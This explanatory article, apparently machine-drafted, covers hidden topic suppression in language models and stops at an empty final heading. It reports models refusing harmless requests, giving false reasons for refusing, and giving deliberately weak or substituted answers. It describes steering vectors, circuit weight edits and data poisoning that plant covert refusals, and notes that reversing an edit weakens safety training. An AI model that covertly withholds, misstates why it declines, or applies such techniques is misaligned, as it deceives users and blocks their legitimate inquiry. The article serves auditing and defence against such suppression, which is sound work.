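# Hidden topic suppression in AI models: how internal edits cause it and how audits find it

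## What topic suppression is and where in an AI system it can sit

Topic suppression occurs when an AI model answers worse on one topic than it could because of how it was made or is run. The models discussed here are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer may want its model to give no help with biological weapons. A government may require companies to keep certain political subjects out of generated text, as China's does. An outsider may tamper with a copy of a model and pass it on. The term applies whether or not the restriction is justified. These cases may differ little technically. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025), for example, treats safety training and censorship as having the same objective, to stop a model from producing what its trainer does not want.

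Such restrictions are hard for outsiders to observe. Liu, Yu and colleagues point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) that anyone can notice and count deleted posts on a social network, but only the user who asked sees a chatbot's refusal. If the chatbot answers but leaves something out, even that user may not notice.

### How a chatbot produces an answer and learns to refuse

A language model works on numbers. Software first cuts the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and swaps each token for a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives, both within one token's list and across the tokens that came before, and outputs new lists. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations, and they exist only while the model processes that particular text. The weights are the stored numbers that fix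 how each layer does its combining, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. If h stands for the activations entering a layer and W for that layer's weights, the output is roughly

h + f(h, W)

where f is a formula that the designers chose in advance. After the last layer, the model turns the activations into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one of the likely tokens, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. An answer of 300 tokens takes 300 such rounds.

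Training sets the weights. In the first stage, pre-training, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. The resulting model can continue almost any text but has not been specifically trained to decline requests.

Refusal comes mostly from fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on a smaller set of examples. In one method, the developer pairs requests the model should decline with replies such as "I can't help with that", and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly to make those replies more probable. In another method, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, people or programs score them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. After enough rounds, a refusal becomes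 the most likely response to any request that resembles the examples. Some harmless requests resemble them too, so fine-tuned models also decline some of those (over-refusal). A developer can use the same training to make a model refuse requests about a single politician or a single branch of engineering.

A model that refuses to answer may still hold the answer internally. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) reports a test in which a model was instructed to withhold an answer and never gave it. Yet a linear decoder, which computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, recovered the answer every time from the token at which the model went on to refuse. The paper cautions that a model may not use information that can be recovered from its activations. Still, the result distinguishes withholding an answer from not knowing it, and most of what follows depends on that distinction.

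### Five places where suppression can sit

The formula above helps show where someone can intervene. They can change the data used to train W, change W itself, or add something to h while the model runs. They can also add text before the user's prompt, which changes the activations from the first layer on. Or they can leave the model unchanged and filter its inputs or outputs.

| Place | How it suppresses a topic | Who can change it | Who can inspect it |
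|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Text on the topic is missing, or slanted text outnumbers it | The developer; indirectly, anyone who controls what appears on the web | Usually the developer alone |
| Weights | Fine-tuning makes refusals or poor answers likely | The developer; for a downloadable model, anyone with a copy | The developer; for a downloadable model, anyone |
| Activations | Software adds a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that pushes behaviour one way | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model |
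| Hidden instructions | The model receives text such as "do not discuss the strike" ahead of the user's message | The provider, or a company building a product on the provider's model | Those same parties, and normally not the user |
| Filters | A classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, blocks or replaces a request or an answer | The provider | The provider; outsiders mostly through the effects |

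What outsiders can check depends heavily on how the developer released the model. Anyone can download, run and examine an open-weight model, but users can reach a closed one only through a website or programming interface, and cannot see its weights or activations. A restriction's location also determines how far it spreads. Liu and colleagues observe that a limit in the provider's serving software applies only to that provider's service, whereas a limit in the weights spreads with every copy that others download and build on.

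The same model weights can produce different answers in different deployments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, that share weights but have different safeguards, so comparing their weights would reveal no difference. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the similar possibility that an open-weight model running on a user's own computer will answer questions that a cloud service blocks.

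How a model refuses gives some clues to where the suppression sits. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, sorted models' refusals to describe political figures into three kinds. They treat error messages and canned refusals, which repeat identical wording in reply to clearly different questions, as signs of a filter. They attribute freshly worded refusals to fine-tuning. These are working assumptions. A hidden instruction can also produce freshly worded refusals, and a model can learn a stock phrase in fine-tuning.

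A ChatGPT user would see only the combined effect of OpenAI's moderation filter and its model. However, OpenAI is unusual in also offering the filter as a separate service, which allowed Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) to test the two separately in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. They used about 3,100 Wikipedia articles. The filter flagged 2.4% of them, and GPT-5 refused to repeat 1.2%. The subjects the filter flagged most often had little in common with those GPT-5 refused most often.

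### Six answers to one question

Suppose a user asks a model, "What happened in the Port Ansel dock strike of 1931, and who was responsible for the deaths?" Port Ansel is an invented town, but suppose the model's training data contained a good account of the strike.

| Form | Answer |
|---|---|
| Full | Dockers struck for eleven days against a wage cut. On 9 March soldiers fired on their march and killed 23 people. An inquiry later found that the governor had ordered the shooting. |
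| Refused | I can't discuss the Port Ansel strike. |
| Deflected | Port Ansel has a long history as a trading port. The city museum is a good place to start if you want to learn more. |
| Incomplete | Dockers struck for eleven days against a wage cut and went back to work on 10 March. |
| False | The deaths occurred when strikers set fire to a warehouse. |
| Deliberately weak | The strike had complex economic and social causes. Tensions rose on both sides, and accounts of the casualties differ. |

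"I can't discuss the Port Ansel strike" is a refusal because it openly declines the request. The deflected, incomplete, false and weak answers look helpful, but they are soft suppression if something caused the model to give them instead of the full answer. For example, a model gives a deliberately weak answer when it could write a fast program but returns a slow one that works. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) describes a related behavior called partial compliance, in which the model gives general information that the user cannot act on, without an "I'm sorry" to show that something is missing.

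Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sensibly sort such answers by what they deliver, since models sometimes announce a refusal and then comply, or agree to help and then don't. Two people who applied the rule to 100 answers agreed in every case on whether the model had complied fully, partly or not at all.

False answers are harder to classify because a fluent one looks like a full answer, and only someone who knows the facts can catch it. Noels and colleagues didn't count them as censorship because they thought a provider was unlikely to make its model invent things on purpose. This keeps ordinary errors out of the figures but risks missing deliberate substitution. When Dai and colleagues asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to repeat a text about Taiwan, it returned a different text that called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China".

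A developer might arrive at soft suppression without wanting to deceive anyone, simply by trying to make the model less abrupt. Li and colleagues cite user research in which people disliked flat refusals more than answers that gave safe general information and withheld the dangerous detail. Dai and colleagues still call such strategies deceptive, because the model appears cooperative while failing to do what the user asked.

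### When suppression is covert

Suppression is covert when nobody has told the user that the topic is off limits and the user cannot recognise from the answer that a restriction is at work. The definition leaves out intent, which Noels and colleagues note that outsiders often cannot establish. The refusal about Port Ansel is not covert, even if nobody ever published a rule about the strike, because the user can see that the topic is restricted. The false answer is covert if no such rule was published.

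Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose a provider's terms of use ban the strike as a topic, and the model applies the ban by giving the weak answer. The suppression is not covert, because the provider has told its users about the ban, but no user can tell whether the ban shaped a particular reply. Anthropic's original safeguards against using Claude Fable 5 to develop rival models are also a borderline case. The company disclosed them in a 319-page document. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), it stated that the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". It is debatable whether disclosure in such a long document informs ordinary users.

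A refusal can also give a false reason. The user then notices the refusal but takes it for a technical limit and doesn't learn that the topic is restricted. If nobody has announced the restriction, the suppression is covert. Real examples are difficult to prove. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 declined to repeat the Wikipedia article "Persecution of Uyghurs in China", mainly citing its length and complexity, yet Dai and colleagues counted more than 380 instances of the same model repeating longer articles. The article was longer than about 97% of the collection, so length may have played some part, but it cannot be the whole explanation.

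A gap caused by sparse training data can look like covert suppression, but it usually isn't. If hardly anyone wrote about Port Ansel, the model's thin answer is the best it can give. The *International AI Safety Report* describes the same effect on a larger scale, with models performing worse overall in languages that have little text online. If the developer removed accounts of the strike from the training data, however, the gap is suppression, because a step in making the model caused it. Censorship of the web is an intermediate case. Noels and colleagues cite a finding that even Western models avoid topics banned in China when users write in Simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland, but not when they write in Traditional Chinese. This counts as topic suppression under the definition, even if the developer was unaware of it, because a censor's deletions shaped what the model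 learned.

### Comparing with a matched control

The definition compares an answer with the one the model could have given, which an auditor cannot observe directly. Auditors therefore usually use a matched control, a similar test case that nobody has reason to suppress. For Port Ansel, the control might be a dock strike in another town in the same decade, with a similar death toll and about as much written about it. Suppose that in 70 of 100 answers about Port Ansel, the model fails to say who gave the order to shoot, compared with 15 of 100 answers about the other strike. The 15 failures reflect the model's ordinary unreliability, so only the difference of 55 percentage points is evidence of suppression.

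Asking 100 times matters because a model can answer the same request differently. Dai and colleagues had seen no refusals from GPT-4.1 for the article "Anti-abortion movements" in their regular checks, but when they repeated the request 100 times, the model refused 75 times. It never refused in 100 requests for "Skilled worker", an unrelated article they chose as a control.

Liu and colleagues built a much closer control than an unrelated request. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the city names and the word for the government, so that each request had a Chinese, a foreign and a fictional version of nearly equal length. Four Chinese-developed models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set abroad and 28.5% of those set in fictional places. The fictional version shows that place names as such do not trigger the refusals,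 so the gap of about 62 points between the Chinese and foreign versions depends on the Chinese setting. Models from American companies also had a gap, of about 23 points, so a large gap alone does not prove that a model follows Chinese political rules. The test also cannot show whether the restriction is in the weights or in a filter.

When a topic has no good match, an auditor can ask different models the same question and compare their answers. *R1dacted* (2025) calls censorship "local" when one model restricts a topic that a reference set of other models answers. Noels and colleagues apply the same idea to omissions. If at least 80% of models mention a fact about a politician, they count its absence from another model's answer as soft censorship. Comparing models is a weaker control than comparing matched topics. Several of the models that omitted most also wrote shorter answers on average,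 which may explain some of their omissions, and a panel drawn mainly from Western companies may exaggerate omissions by models from elsewhere. The comparison also misses any fact that most of the models suppress, because that fact never reaches the 80% threshold.

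## Steering a model to refuse one topic while it runs

Whoever runs a model can make it refuse a topic without further training. The software adds a steering vector to the model's activations partway through the computation, and the later layers then compute from the altered activations. Researchers have found it fairly easy to make a vector that causes refusals, but much harder to confine the refusals to one topic.

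### The refusal direction

The idea goes back to Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran chat models on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones and recorded the activations at the last few tokens before the answer begins. Then they averaged each group and subtracted:

r = (mean activations on harmful requests) − (mean activations on harmless requests)

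The result, r, is a list of numbers as long as the activations for one token, which is 4,096 numbers in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Averaging evens out most of the differences in subject, length and wording between individual requests, so r mainly reflects what separates the two groups. Each layer and token position gives a different candidate for r. The researchers tried the candidates on 32 further requests of each kind and kept the most effective one. They call it the refusal direction because one can picture a list of numbers as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number.

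This difference could be a by-product of refusing rather than its cause, so the researchers altered it to see whether refusals changed. When they added r to the activations at a single layer, the models refused harmless instructions. Asked for three health benefits of yoga, Google's Gemma 7B declined on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". When the researchers removed r from the activations, the models refused far fewer harmful requests. They found both effects across 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They counted refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", which catches open refusals but would miss most soft suppression.

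### Whether one direction is enough

Later research found that refusal has a more complicated structure. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) started from a random direction, rather than an average of activations, and adjusted it step by step until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and removing it made the model answer harmful ones. They found several refusal directions in the same model, some of which worked independently of one another. They also found "cones", in which any mixture of a few basic directions controls refusal too.

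Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, asked whether such differences matter. They computed 11 directions from different kinds of prompts that a model might decline, including harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, on a scale where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles, so they were clearly distinct. Yet adding any one of them to Gemma 2 9B, at the strength reported, made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and at least 93% of harmless ones. Two other models behaved similarly, although the direction from incomplete questions had a weaker effect on them.

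The choice of direction mostly changed the wording of the refusals. The direction derived from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, while others produced moral judgments, professional disclaimers or warnings about illegality.

The number of directions needed may depend on the kind of refusal. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang and Miehling (2026) found that one direction reliably controls refusals that come from safety training, but even five do not fully capture refusals in general contexts. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that mistaken refusals of harmless requests are spread over more dimensions than refusals of harmful ones.

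Steering along one direction is usually enough to make a model refuse, but not enough to limit its refusals to the topic the operator chose. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes an attempt to make a model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family refuse political questions by steering alone. The model refused up to 72% of political prompts, with a modest rise in refusals of general ones. When the researchers tried to raise this to 100%, the model also refused most general prompts and became largely unusable.

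### Adding a switch that recognises the topic

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, tackled this problem with a switch. Their method, known as CAST and developed mainly at IBM Research, checks what a request is about and adds the refusal vector only if the topic matches:

h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · α · v

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
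| h, h′ | The activations at a layer before and after steering |
| v | The vector that produces the refusal |
| α | The strength with which the software adds v |
| c | The condition vector, which recognises the topic |
| proj_c h | The part of h that lies along c, equal to ((h·c)/(c·c)) c |
| sim | Cosine similarity |
| f | The switch: 1 if the similarity is above a threshold θ, otherwise 0 (not the f that stood for a layer's formula earlier) |

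Suppose that an activation h consisted of only two numbers, with c = (1, 0), θ = 0.8, v = (0, −1) and α = 2. If h = (3, 1), its part along c is (3, 0), and the cosine similarity between the two is 3/√10, or about 0.95. This exceeds 0.8, so f = 1 and the software adds α·v, which changes h to (3, −1). If h = (1, 3), its part along c is (1, 0) and the similarity is 1/√10, or about 0.32, so f = 0 and h stays the same. The similarity depends only on the angle between h and c, so (30, 10) also scores 0.95.

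Scores in real models are far lower, because thousands of numbers encode many things besides the topic. In Hermes 2 Pro, one of the models that Lee and colleagues used, the best threshold for harmful requests was 0.048, and the switch turned on when the score fell below the threshold rather than above it. Which side indicates the topic varies from layer to layer, so the operator has to find out by testing.

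To obtain v, Lee and colleagues compared refusals with helpful answers. They took 100 ordinary instructions, such as "Explain dark matter", and followed each with 100 typical openings of either kind ("Sorry I can't" or "Sure! Let me"). Both sides used the same instructions, so v reflects the act of refusing rather than any particular subject. To obtain c, they compared prompts on the chosen topic with prompts on other topics. They computed both vectors with principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction along which data varies most. An automated search then picked the layer, the threshold, and whether a match should score above or below it, using the combination that best sorted the training prompts. Most of the experiments take less than an hour to repeat.

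Using separate vectors makes sense if models represent a request's content separately from the decision to refuse it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) offers some evidence that they do. In GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, the direction that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests had a cosine similarity of only 0.16 with the refusal direction. An operator can therefore try to attach a refusal to any topic the model recognises, whether or not it relates to harm.

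### How well CAST worked in its own tests

Lee and colleagues first tried to make models refuse harmful requests in general. They built the condition vector from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and an equal number of ordinary ones, then tested it on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones. Refusals of harmful prompts rose from 45.8% to 90.7% in Qwen 1.5 Chat, from 53.1% to 86.2% in OLMo SFT and from 19.3% to 83.3% in Hermes 2 Pro. Refusals of harmless prompts rose by no more than 2.2 percentage points in any model. Without the condition vector, the same refusal vector increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts.

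The next experiments are closer to topic suppression. The researchers rewrote each of 1,300 everyday prompts into versions involving sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health advice. They used 700 prompts per category to build the vectors and 500 to test them. With the vectors, they could make a model refuse requests in a single category, or combine conditions into rules such as "if the request is about hate speech or legal opinions, refuse".

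Reversing the comparison gives the opposite kind of rule, "if the request is not about legal advice, refuse", which a company might want for a specialised assistant. The rule also covered subjects that the researchers had not used to build the vectors, including gambling and malware, because the switch only has to detect that a request is not about the permitted subject.

Restricting a model to hate speech worked better than restricting it to legal opinions, since hate speech differs more in meaning from the other categories. Adding training examples soon stopped helping. Lee and colleagues suggest that performance depends more on how well the model already represents a concept than on the amount of data. If so, a censor could more easily suppress a broad and distinctive subject than the Port Ansel strike, which a model may represent much like any other dock strike. Their experiments did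 not test topics this narrow.

### Re-tests on other models

*C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) compares plain steering and CAST with a new method that edits the model's weights. The comparison used Lee and colleagues' prompts on six models from the Llama and Gemma families. Unmodified, these models refused at most 1.4% of harmless prompts. With plain steering, they refused between 22.2% and 68.0%, depending on the model.

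CAST did much better in some cases and failed in others:

| Model and topic | Prompts on the topic refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, crime planning | 81.8% | 1.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, hate speech | 90.2% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, sexual content | 9.8% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, crime planning | 65.4% | 48.6% |

The Llama 3.1 8B result resembles those Lee and colleagues reported. On Llama 3.2 3B, the switch seems to have stayed off for most of the prompts that should have turned it on. On Llama 3.2 1B, CAST refused exactly as many harmless prompts as plain steering did, which suggests that the switch was on nearly all the time.

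These comparisons come from researchers with a rival method, who ran each test with a single random seed. They also had to find their own settings for most of the models, so better tuning might have prevented some of the failures. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) shows that a switch can be very selective. Steering every prompt blocked 86.0% of harmless prompts, while using a similar switch blocked 12.0%, the same as for the unmodified model. However, those harmless prompts came from the collection used to train the switch, so the result would probably be worse on other prompts.

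A more demanding test uses harmless prompts that resemble the forbidden ones. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) started from harmful requests that a model had actually answered. For each one they generated ten harmless neighbours, five with the same sentence structure and five that reused its key words. They applied CAST to stop the harmful answers. The share of harmless neighbours that the model did not refuse fell from 97.1% to 70.8% on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 98.8% to 76.8% on Gemma 3 4B. The models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, dropped by only 0.07 and 0.52 percentage points. A model's score on a general benchmark can therefore barely change even when the model refuses about a quarter of the harmless questions close to the target.

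This complicates the use of matched controls. An auditor who compares Port Ansel with another dock strike wants the two to be as similar as possible, but the more similar they are, the more likely both are to trigger the switch. That would shrink the gap between them and make the suppression look weaker than it is. A less similar control, such as a question about a railway opened in the same decade, would help reveal this.

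### What the errors look like to a user

When the switch turns on by mistake, the model refuses an innocent question. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B. Asked for the easiest way to leave a job, the unmodified model advised the user to check the employment contract, talk to a manager and give formal notice. The steered model replied, "I can't provide information on how to sever your employment with a company." The vector targeted what the researchers call self-awareness, not refusal, so an operator may accidentally suppress answers while trying to change something else.

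A refusal like this shows the user that something has gone wrong, but the stated reason may be misleading. The yoga answer cited the dangers of exercise, when the real cause was the vector the researchers had added. A direction taken from incomplete questions could make the model respond to a clear question about Port Ansel as if the question were unclear. If the restriction were also unannounced, it would be covert, even though it uses the same software as an open refusal.

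When the switch fails to turn on, the user gets the full answer. Someone who asks "Who was responsible for the deaths at Port Ansel?" might be refused, while someone who asks about "the events of March 1931" learns that the governor ordered the shooting. The model would seem erratic to people who compared its answers. An auditor learns more by rewording a question than by repeating it. In the version of CAST that Kasliwal and colleagues ran, the software checks the topic only while the model reads the prompt, so an identical prompt should produce practically the same score each time.

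Steering can also produce soft suppression. According to *Refusal Steering*, suitable training examples can produce a vector that makes the model change the subject or omit information instead of refusing. In *GAPS*, Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect when they steered models away from mentioning everyday concepts such as football and church. With CAST, Gemma 3 4B mentioned the concepts about 65% as often as usual. A refinement that adjusts only some of the numbers in the activations reduced this to about 49%. The model's MMLU performance barely changed in either case. The method is still crude, since about half the mentions remained, but readers would see no refusal where the others had been suppressed.

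### Why the stored weights show nothing

Steering changes h but not the weights, W. The vectors, threshold and strength are separate data, which the software running the model applies through a hook, a piece of code that runs whenever the computation reaches a chosen layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, Kasliwal and colleagues checked the topic at layer 6 and added the refusal vector at layers 17 to 24. That takes nine vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or fewer than 37,000 numbers in all, compared with the model's 8 billion weights.

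The provider's checkpoint would therefore be identical to the original, and if run on another computer without the hook, it would give the full account of the strike. To find the cause directly, an auditor would need to inspect the software or the activations on the provider's own machines. The auditor could still miss the hook, because an operator can switch it on only for certain users or for a single afternoon and then remove it.

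One drawback for an operator is that downloaded copies of the weights do not include the restriction. The hook also adds some computation to every request, and not all of the fast software that companies use to serve models supports it. Kasliwal and colleagues cite these last two drawbacks as a reason to put the refusal into the weights instead, where it needs no special software.

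## Writing a refusal into the weights

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can also make it refuse a topic by changing them. They can retrain a chosen part of the network, or hide refusals in the examples someone else will train on.

A weight edit can target one topic without the separate topic check that CAST uses, because the effect of a changed weight depends on the activations it acts on. Training can find changes that make a refusal likely when the activations encode a request about crime but have little effect when they encode one about yoga.

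### Locating and editing the part that drives refusal

Kasliwal and colleagues developed C-ΔΘ, the method they compared with CAST, to make models refuse one category of harmful request. It finds the part of the network that drives refusal, called a circuit, and changes only the weights in that part.

To find the circuit, the researchers run the model twice on the same harmful prompt, once followed by the opening of a refusal and once by the opening of a helpful answer. They then estimate how much the model's prediction of the next token would change if a single number inside the refusing run took its value from the complying run. A large change means that the number matters for refusal. Testing every swap would take too long, so they use a technique called EAP-IG, which estimates the effects from how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in each number. They average these estimates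 over many prompts and keep the numbers with the largest effects.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Kasliwal and colleagues scored 126,976 numbers, 4,096 from each of 31 layers, and kept the top 20%. The weights that produce these numbers make up less than 5% of the model. Most belong to the early layers and the last one. The researchers think this is why the edit does little harm to reasoning, which they associate with the middle layers.

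Next, they make two copies of the model and fine-tune both on the same harmful prompts, allowing only the selected weights to change. One copy learns to begin with a refusal and the other with agreement. They add the difference between the copies to the original model:

θ′ = θ₀ + α · Δθ, where Δθ = θ⁺ − θ⁻

θ₀ denotes the original weights, θ⁺ the refusing copy's weights, θ⁻ the complying copy's weights and α the strength of the edit. Suppose a weight starts at 0.50 and ends at 0.53 in the refusing copy and 0.49 in the complying one. The difference is 0.04, so with α = 1.5 the edited weight is 0.50 + 1.5 × 0.04 = 0.56. If another weight rises from 0.50 to 0.52 in both copies, the difference is zero and the edited weight stays at 0.50. The subtraction removes what both copies learned from the prompts and leaves what separates refusing from complying.

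The researchers tried values of α between 0.1 and 3. They looked for the one that produced the most refusals on the topic while keeping refusals of harmless prompts below 10%, or 15% for health and legal advice.

### What the edit changed, and what benchmarks showed

Kasliwal and colleagues tested the method on the same six models as CAST, with five categories of request. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent, were:

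| Category edited | Refusals in that category, before and after | Harmless prompts refused after | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1.2 | 63.1 | 84.4 | 73.9 |
| Crime | 42.2 → 83.6 | 2.6 | 64.1 | 83.2 | 73.0 |
| Hate speech | 61.8 → 83.6 | 1.0 | 63.2 | 84.3 | 74.3 |
| Health advice | 12.2 → 51.4 | 10.8 | 62.3 | 83.6 | 68.9 |
| Legal advice | 4.4 → 42.6 | 6.2 | 63.5 | 84.0 | 68.9 |
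| Sexual content | 8.4 → 63.8 | 7.2 | 62.3 | 83.8 | 65.4 |

The crime edit nearly doubled refusals of crime prompts, yet the model's score rose by 1.0 point on MMLU and fell by 1.2 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Someone who saw only these scores could not tell which checkpoint had been edited. After the sexual-content edit, the model's score fell by 8.5 points on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions. Someone might find a drop that large suspicious, but could not identify the topic from it. An edit limited to the Port Ansel strike would be even harder to notice, since a general benchmark is unlikely to include any questions about it.

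The crime edit did raise refusal rates on safety benchmarks. The rate rose from 84.5% to 100% on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and from 32.0% to 83.8% on WildJailbreak, whose requests are worded to get around safety training. These benchmarks don't measure whether the model also refuses requests it should answer, so a reader would take the higher scores as signs of the safer model the researchers intended.

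The method worked less well on health and legal advice. After the health edit, Llama 3.1 8B still answered almost half of the targeted prompts and refused about one harmless prompt in nine. Gemma 3 12B refused only 14.2% of the health prompts. Kasliwal and colleagues explain that the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable requests is less distinct inside the models in these areas, so the method has less of a boundary to strengthen.

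The edits also affected categories other than the ones they were named for. On SORRY-Bench, another collection of requests that a model might refuse, the crime edit raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of sexual prompts from 67.5% to 97.5% and of health prompts from 50% to 90%. The circuits for different categories overlap. For an average pair of categories, 57% of the numbers selected for either one were selected for both. The edit seems to have made the model stricter about questionable requests in general, but not about clearly harmless ones. That suits a safety team better than a censor who wants to suppress one subject without affecting related ones.

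It is also unclear how much the exact location of the edit matters. When the researchers edited the same type of weights in Llama 3.1 8B without selecting a circuit, the model refused 86.0% of crime prompts but also 15.4% of harmless ones, so the selection helped. On Gemma 3 4B, however, editing the parts that scored *lowest* for refusal still made the model refuse 79.8% of crime prompts, compared with 90.8% for the circuit. Both edits led to refusals of 2.8% of harmless prompts, so someone could have restricted this model fairly well without finding the right location.

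C-ΔΘ produces open refusals, and it recommends that anyone releasing an edited model document which weights they changed, how strongly and for which categories. But the edited model works equally well without this documentation. C-ΔΘ also describes a plan to restrict access to the circuit maps and Δθ, because subtracting Δθ instead of adding it would weaken a model's safety training. The same files would also be very useful to an outside auditor.

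### Planting refusals in training data

Someone who cannot edit a model's weights directly may still be able to influence them through the training data, which is known as data poisoning. Developers often fine-tune on examples gathered from volunteers, contractors or public collections, and an attacker could have supplied some of them.

Shu and colleagues gave an early demonstration with refusals in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023). They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain why it could not answer a set of ordinary questions. They then paired the explanations with the original questions and included these pairs as 1% to 10% of a set of 52,000 training examples. They used this data to fine-tune three versions of OPT, an open-weight model from Meta, with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion weights.

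The models learned to write new refusals for questions they had not seen in training. When asked which US state produces the most pineapples, a poisoned model replied that it had no access to "real-time information or current data", while the same model trained on clean data answered Hawaii.

These refusals look innocent because chatbots do have such limits. A language model may be unable to look up today's prices or see a photograph, and developers train models to say so. The reasons also fit the questions, so a user who is told that air-conditioner repairs need a professional technician has little cause to suspect tampering. Although the model openly declines to answer, the suppression is therefore covert.

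The attack was weak by later standards. Even with the most poisoned data, the models gave reasoned refusals to at most a few hundred of about 15,000 test questions, or roughly 3%. The count included only answers containing the phrase "as an AI", so it may have missed some refusals. The models also refused all sorts of questions, so the experiment demonstrated covert over-refusal rather than suppression of a chosen topic.

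Shu and colleagues reported that the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. The MMLU scores are weak evidence of this. The 1.3-billion-weight model scored 25.39% when clean and 25.36% when poisoned, but MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would yield about 25% and the clean model's score had almost no room to fall. Kasliwal and colleagues' results are better evidence that benchmarks can miss a refusal edit, because Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.1% before the edit.

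*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) reports a much stronger effect with the same poisoned examples. Quantization rounds a model's weights so that it needs less memory, and many people run models in this compressed form. The researchers produced versions of two small models, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B, that refused less than 1% of 1,500 ordinary questions at full precision. Compressed copies refused between 23.4% and 39.1%, giving plausible reasons. Testing the published checkpoint may therefore reveal little about how the compressed copy on a user's computer behaves, so an auditor needs to test both.

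### Poisoning aimed at one subject

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* that an attacker could make a model struggle to classify, summarise, edit or translate any text containing a chosen phrase, such as "Joe Biden". This is closer to soft suppression, since the model attempts the task but does it badly.

In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) made models refuse harmless questions about a political party. They used parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) to train a LoRA adapter, a small add-on that changes a model's behaviour without altering its original weights. Of the 10,000 training examples, 1,200 taught the restriction. Some paired questions about the US Democratic Party with refusals, and others repeated the questions with another party's name and a normal answer. These pairs could teach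 the model to refuse based on the party's name rather than the type of question.

With the adapters, four models with 7 to 13 billion weights refused 90% to 93% of questions about the Democratic Party, but only 1% to 2.5% of questions on other topics. Results were similar for questions about men and for questions asked from the perspective of gamers or lawyers. The researchers used only 100 test questions per subject and generated both these and the training examples with AI. Questions from real users would vary more, and the models might refuse fewer of them.

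Narrower subjects needed less poisoned data. When refusals made up 2% of the training data, Llama 2 7B refused 68% of questions on average across the four subjects. When the researchers targeted only the Democratic Party's health policy, 0.2% of the data (20 examples in a set of 10,000) was enough to produce refusal rates of 73% in Llama 2 7B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that someone could suppress a subject as narrow as the Port Ansel strike with very little data, provided the model can distinguish it from other strikes.

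Al Mamun and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why refusals are easier to train than new answers. They measure how far training has to shift a model's probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. If the model refuses a question with probability p and the attacker wants probability q, the smallest possible shift is

D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

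If a model refuses the Port Ansel question 1% of the time, raising that to 90% gives a D of about 3.8. A false story about strikers setting fire to a warehouse might start with a probability of one in a million, and raising that to 90% gives a D of about 12.1. The shift is larger if training also has to change how the model tells the story. This argument works only if the model is more likely to refuse than to tell the false story before training, and D does not measure how many examples the training would take. Still, the comparison suggests that it is harder for a censor to make a model tell convincing falsehoods than to make it refuse.

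Refusals can also cause harm that nobody recognises as a refusal, such as a job rejection. In one experiment, Al Mamun and colleagues trained a model to refuse to summarise the CVs of Stanford graduates. They then had it screen job applicants by summarising each CV and judging whether the applicant suited the job. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the model rejected 27% of suitable Stanford applicants, but only 2% when the same CVs named other universities.

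### How few documents are enough

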